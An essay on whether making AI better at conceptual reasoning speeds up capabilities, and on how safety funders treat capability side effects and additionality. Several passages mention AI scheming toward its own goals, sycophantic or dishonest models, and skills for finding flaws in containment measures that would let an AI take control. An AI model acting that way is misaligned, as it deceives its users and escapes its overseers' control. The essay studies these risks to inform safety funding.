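In 2026, safety researchers argued over whether to make AI better at philosophy and alignment research. Much of the work in both fields requires conceptual reasoning, the kind people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests of conceptual reasoning into a single score. The team, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, hopes that AI will help people understand and plan for the risks they face.

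John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suggested that the most likely route to disaster is AI "slop", meaning work that looks sound but isn't, rather than scheming, in which an AI secretly works towards its own goals. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* finds this plausible and infers that the interests of safety and capability researchers partly overlap, since both want AI whose work they can rely on.

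A critic on LessWrong replied that the convergence is the problem. Models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses hold back both alignment research and the invention of new architectures and training methods. Fixing them would speed up AI progress in general and leave less time for work that better AI can't hurry much, such as passing a bill in Congress.

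A researcher who prepares philosophy data for AI models answered that the added acceleration would be small, because companies already train the shared skills directly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a skill improves with the logarithm of the total effort spent on it, and companies have spent 1,000 units on AI research skills and 10 on philosophy. One more unit adds ln(1,001/1,000), or 0.001, to the research skills and ln(11/10), or 0.095, to philosophy, about 95 times as much.

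The critic found it hard to believe three things at once: that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that companies have already found the easy improvements in capabilities. The defender answered that a task can combine neglected skills with heavily trained ones. For example, one of the few remaining speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in general.

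This answer is good if the work produces data, but weaker if it produces a new training technique, which might spread to other skills as step-by-step reasoning did. The defender agreed that techniques usually generalise and preferred to work on data, for instance by recording philosophers' discussions. Capability researchers had often told the defender that philosophy data was too unlike what customers use models for to help much. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from people who have a reason to notice useful data.

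The critic also doubted that more skill would be enough, because people have to trust an AI before they hand alignment research over to it, and current models can still be sycophantic or dishonest. The defender thought models were aligned well enough for ordinary training to keep making them more useful, and pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did. But people can check experiments fairly well, and the critic was worried about work that is hard to verify, where a capable but untrustworthy assistant could do the most damage.

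The critic and the defender also disagreed about politics. The critic expected AI that was good at lobbying to benefit companies most, because they have the best models, and thought companies would not lobby for a pause. The defender proposed training AI to judge whether a pause is needed, which should favour whichever side is right. But this depends on decision-makers listening to the AI, and they may not if its judgement threatens their business.

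The defender considered a different side effect much more serious than faster progress. Some skills, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain an AI, would help it take control from people but are far from anything companies are trying to train. Because so little effort goes into these skills, a small project could improve them a lot, as it could with philosophy.

*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) raises a related objection. It argues that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that their poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops the misalignment from turning into scheming. Improving that reasoning, it argues, would produce coherently misaligned agents sooner and at a lower level of other abilities, so people would get less safety work out of AI before it became dangerous. The proposal it answers also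 treated scheming as a more important danger than faster progress, but its supporters expected conceptual reasoning to "accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming".

A developer could test part of this by training one copy of a model on conceptual reasoning and another, for equally long, on something unrelated, then comparing the two on philosophy, AI research, defeating safeguards and scheming. If only philosophy improved, the defenders would have a much stronger case. The LessWrong critic has said that examples of narrow gains without a more general mechanism would be persuasive. If scheming also rose, that would support williawa. A null result on today's models might not hold for more capable ones. The comparison would also miss any technique that another team later adapted for a different purpose, as H3's designers did with induction heads.

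## Funding rules for work that serves both ends

Researchers can leave open how much safety and capability work overlap, but a funder has to accept or reject each proposal, usually before anyone knows how the work will affect capability. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, wrote an unusually direct rule. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, some of it from Open Philanthropy, for research on making machine learning systems safe. It excluded proposals whose safety gains would come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures such as accuracy.

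### What the NSF rule excludes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans. One team proposes to train it on more scans so that it makes fewer mistakes. Patients would be safer, but only because the model had become more accurate, so the rule excludes the project. Another team wants the model to detect scans from unfamiliar kinds of machines and pass them to a doctor. That project is eligible even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

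The LessWrong post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* described research with high capability externalities as "explicitly out of scope". A commenter replied that the wording is narrower, excluding work that creates safety merely by removing incompetence, as measured by standard tests. It may still allow work that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and its circumstances) or produces insights more useful to capability researchers than to safety researchers.

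The commenter read the rule correctly. The rule concerns where the safety gain comes from, whereas a capability externality is something else the project produces. The table applies both tests to the scan projects and to two pieces of research from before the programme.

| Project | NSF's rule | A ban on large capability externalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the scan reader on more scans | Excluded | Allowed, because the gain is specialised |
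| Passing unfamiliar scans to a doctor | Allowed | Allowed |
| RLHF on GPT-3 | Probably allowed | Depends on whether usefulness counts |
| Explaining induction heads | Probably allowed | Allowed, unless reviewers foresaw later uses |

RLHF would probably have passed NSF's test because, on its own, it lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard benchmarks, so its safety gains can't have come from raising those scores. It would therefore have been eligible for funding, even though it has had perhaps the largest commercial effect of any safety research.

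NSF evidently didn't choose topics solely by their capability side effects. Its list of possible topics includes methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and for changing that logic directly to improve performance. A separate clause excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Hendrycks considers adversarial robustness one of the areas with the fewest capability side effects.

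The word "primarily" leaves mixed cases to reviewers' judgment, but each proposal had to include a plain-English account of the safety property, the conditions under which it should hold, and a plan for testing it. If a proposal lacked these sections, NSF returned it without reading it. An applicant who offered only better accuracy would have had trouble filling them in. NSF announced $10.9 million in first awards and has since archived the call.

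### Other funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a larger call. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it set aside about $40 million for technical safety research, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The accompanying guide to 21 research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), has no general rule on capability gains, but some of its conditions for particular areas bear on them.

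For research on jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a harmful goal, not cases where it gets confused or makes things up. It expected incompetent failures to go away as developers made models more capable. This criterion is close to the separability rule that Ren and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. For research on getting small models to do more of their reasoning in readable text, applicants had to go further "than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do".

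In other areas, Open Philanthropy worried about too little capability. It preferred proposals for more transparent model designs to include an analysis of how much harder those designs would make it to reach leading performance, which is a way of estimating the alignment tax. It also welcomed research that uses a model's internals to bring out its full abilities in safety tests, and noted that a strong version of this technique could raise capability after training. It was apparently willing to fund work that raised capability if the work had a clear safety use.

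Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, the funder has put more emphasis on neglected problems. *Project Tailwind*, which it launched in September 2026, asks founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns". *About Project Tailwind* cites examples from other industries, such as aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators. The funder has also paid for a capability directly because it expected the capability to do good. Its *Request for Proposals* sought AI that would improve forecasting and reasoning, but the funder closed the call in February 2026 and is winding down the fund behind it.

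The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads a coalition of public, charitable and corporate funders called the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That round is now closed, and AISI doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for a first application: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. None mentions effects on capability or whether the work would happen without the grant. AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope as stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them. It doesn't mention capability effects either.

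AISI does ask about the counterfactual for its Challenge Fund, where it seeks research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (UK AISI, *Grants*). Only universities and non-profit organisations can apply to that fund, whereas companies could apply to the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's criteria omit the question, although it matters more there because a company is more likely than a university to have a commercial reason to do the work anyway.

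Private funders also differ. The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests studying whether training can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones. In cybersecurity, this might mean getting better at detecting attacks without getting better at evading detection. Such differential progress is a suggested topic, and applicants may propose others. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offered up to $5 million in 2026 for research on understanding and controlling AI risks "while enabling their trustworthy deployment", so wider use of AI is part of the purpose. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* supports AI-driven science and AI safety in the same hubs.

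### Additionality

AISI's Challenge Fund and Open Philanthropy's condition on readable reasoning both concern additionality, the part of a project's effect that would not have occurred without the funder. Additionality can matter a great deal, for example, when a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same.

| | Project X | Project Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 10 | 3 |
| Acceleration of AI | 1 | 0 |
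| Chance that it happens anyway | 80% | 10% |
| Added safety | 2 | 2.7 |
| Added acceleration | 0.2 | 0 |

If X has an 80% chance of going ahead without the funder, the grant makes a difference only 20% of the time, so it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of safety on average. For Y the figure is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Y is the better grant although X is the better project. More generally,

$$\text{added value}=(1-q)(S-cA)$$

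where q is the chance that the project happens anyway, S is its safety benefit, A is the acceleration it causes, and c is the amount of safety that would make up for one unit of acceleration.

If X's chance of happening anyway falls to 50%, its added value is 0.5 × (10 − c), which exceeds Y's 2.7 when c is less than 4.6. The next table gives the highest such chance at which X still matches Y.

| Safety needed to make up for one unit of acceleration | Highest chance for X |
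| --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 4.6 | 50% |
| 7 | 10% |

Above 7.3, X loses even if nobody else would ever do it.

Acceleration matters much less than additionality when c is small. With c at 1, acceleration reduces X's value from 10 to 9, and the 80% chance that X would happen anyway then reduces it to 1.8. If the small-share reply is correct and side effects usually cancel only a little of the benefit, funders should spend more effort finding out who else would pay than estimating acceleration.

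The same formula limits the common excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* calls this the best argument for ignoring capability effects, and says someone else will probably do the work within about six months. Its author had given up ambitious projects out of concern about capabilities, and each time saw someone else do something similar soon afterwards. But the author also worried that researchers may believe the argument because they want to carry on with their work. In the formula, 1 − q multiplies safety as well as acceleration, so a researcher who says the acceleration would have happened anyway has to discount the safety benefit by the same amount, unless others would have done only the capability part.

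That exception could be valuable. Suppose companies have an 80% chance of producing X's capability gain on their own but only a 30% chance of producing its safety gain, perhaps because the safety gain depends on tests they have no reason to build. A grant for X then adds an expected 7 units of safety and 0.2 units of acceleration, which is better than Y unless c is above 21.5.

Timing can also change the ranking. So far the example has assumed that a project that would happen without the grant would happen just as soon. Suppose instead that X would provide 1 unit of safety a year for ten years before becoming obsolete, and that anyone else would finish it a year later. The grant then adds 10 units in the 20% of cases where nobody else would do X and 1 unit in the other 80%, for an average of 2.8. The same adjustment raises Y only to 2.73, so X is now slightly ahead, although even a small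 deduction for acceleration would put it behind again.

A $1 million grant for X also replaces, on average, $800,000 that someone else would have spent. If an AI company would have spent it, the company can use the savings for another safety project or a bigger training run, and the funder can't control which.

### The case for and against paying for overlap

A funder that avoids overlap may end up supporting methods that nobody uses. Companies adopted RLHF without a regulator forcing them to, but a method that only adds cost needs a law, a demanding customer or an unusually conscientious developer. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of adopting X's results but only a 30% chance of adopting Y's. If we ignore acceleration, X adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units of safety and Y adds 0.3 × 2.7 = 0.81, even though X would probably have happened anyway. Y would add more safety than X only if its chance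 of adoption were above two-thirds.

Open Philanthropy had a similar concern about impractical research. It set a high bar for proposals on more transparent model designs because it thought the topic had been more intellectually appealing than tractable. It also preferred radically new training methods to have some chance of competing with current ones on compute efficiency, though it remained open to ideas that needed more compute.

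Whatever makes a method easy to adopt also gives companies a reason to develop it. A funder that scores proposals on adoption, but not on whether the work would happen without its money, will tend to choose work that companies would have paid for. The Alignment Project runs this risk because it asks applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators but doesn't ask who else might fund the work.

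However, companies won't pay for everything that would help them. A technique that makes every developer's models a little safer may be worth a great deal in total without repaying the company that invents it. In Tsoy's model, a provider can underinvest for this kind of reason. Public money is therefore useful even for research with obvious commercial value. The strongest candidates for public funding are methods that are easy to copy, because a company has more reason to pay for a method it can keep to itself.

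Corporate donations to the Alignment Project can support arguments for either keeping or reducing public funding. UK AISI reports that OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, about a fifth. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay for some research it doesn't control, so governments might be able to pay less. But companies might contribute to shared research only when others do, in which case public money brings in private money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

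The case against a grant is stronger when the money goes to a company with a product. Suppose a start-up that sells monitoring software for AI agents applies for £500,000. If investors would have backed it anyway, the grant mostly benefits the owners. If investors thought the market was too small, the grant may create a safeguard that wouldn't otherwise exist. The Alignment Project can also introduce applicants to private investors who want to back commercial alignment products. Unlike a grant, an investment gives the backer a share of any profit, but investors look for paying customers, so they are unlikely to support the safety work that most needs a grant. A subsidised safeguard may also lead to risk compensation if it lets a customer deploy something more dangerous.

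The fact that safety work would also raise AI capability is, on its own, a weak reason for a funder to reject a proposal. The funder has a much better reason if a company would pay for the same work.

### Conditions on grants

A funder can accept a project on conditions, such as asking grantees to measure safety and capability separately. Open Philanthropy suggested that new tests of harmful behaviour should ideally also measure any loss of general capability. A funder worried about acceleration would want to measure gains too, which requires a comparison model given the same amount of training without the safety method. Training that model could roughly double the computing bill.

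Grantees could also game the measurements. They might choose capability tests on which their method makes little difference, or prompt the model badly so that it seems no more capable. The funder can fix the tests in advance, but then grantees can tune their method to them. A strict limit of 1 point on capability gains would rule out a method that improves safety by 20 points and capability by 2, but allow one that improves safety by 2 points and capability by nothing. Requiring grantees to report both numbers instead avoids this problem. AISI already pays Alignment Project grantees monthly in arrears after they report on milestones, which would let it enforce such a requirement, though a small organisation may struggle to wait for the money.

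Funders can ask applicants what would happen without the grant, which takes perhaps a page to answer. This condition is the easiest to game, since every applicant has a reason to say the work would not happen. An applicant who admits to having another offer may lose to one who hides it. Funders can ask for a list of other applications and check with the companies most likely to do similar work, but those companies may not want to reveal their plans.

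Following up on rejected proposals would give better evidence than applicants' claims about whether a project would happen without the grant. In the Alignment Project's first round, AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, which left about 40 shortlisted projects unfunded. If AISI checked on them a year later and found that 20 had gone ahead with other money, it could start from a 50% chance that a shortlisted project would happen anyway. With only 40 projects, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. The estimate might also be too low, because the rejected projects were probably weaker than the funded ones and would have had more trouble finding another backer.

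Outside reviewers can question an applicant's claims about both side effects and additionality. The Alignment Project's panel for full applications is independent of the researchers who help applicants write them. But review takes time, and the people best able to recognise a capability advance often work for companies that could use it. Members of the Alignment Project's coalition, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, may also each score applications by their own criteria. These companies know a lot about what the industry would do anyway, but they have an interest in the answer. Applicants can game the review by describing a dual-purpose method only as safety work. Some side effects are also nearly impossible to predict, such as the use of research on induction heads to design H3.

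Limits on publication deal with side effects more directly. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts* mentions changing how researchers publish as an alternative to dropping a project. A funder might ask a grantee to share a method with safety teams first and publish the details six months later. This has serious drawbacks, because other researchers can't check or extend work they haven't seen, and academics need publications to get jobs. The post even says it would be good for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group that kept some of its research secret, to publish ideas that might advance capabilities, because machine learning researchers would take the institute's concerns more seriously if it published a paper they admired.

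Secrecy is also easy to abuse. A grantee could withhold disappointing results by claiming they are dangerous. A company could use the same excuse to keep a publicly funded technique from its competitors, and the funder would have paid for a private advantage. Restrictions make most sense for a specific method with an obvious dangerous use, and an outside reviewer should agree to them before the grantee knows the results.

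Finally, a funder can pay for only the public part that companies neglect. Suppose X costs $1 million, of which $800,000 would improve one company's product and $200,000 would pay for open tests and a version that other developers could use. If the company would fund its own improvements but not the public part, the funder can achieve nearly as much by paying $200,000 as by paying the full $1 million. Independent testing and incident investigation, which Coefficient Giving admires in other industries, suit this approach because no developer can credibly provide them for itself.

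Dividing a project in this way takes negotiation, and the public part may be useless if the company later refuses access to its model. A company can also exploit the arrangement by cancelling a public release it had planned to pay for and then applying for a grant to restore it. A funder also has to keep checking what companies already do, because the readable reasoning that Open Philanthropy wanted beyond commercial practice in 2025 may be an ordinary product feature a year later.

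Funders should impose fewer of these conditions on smaller grants. If a proper comparison model costs $20,000 to train, it would use 0.4% of a $5 million grant but 40% of the $50,000 in credits that Thinking Machines offers. For a grant that small, a funder would do better to ask a few questions about who else might fund the work and save the detailed measurements for larger projects.
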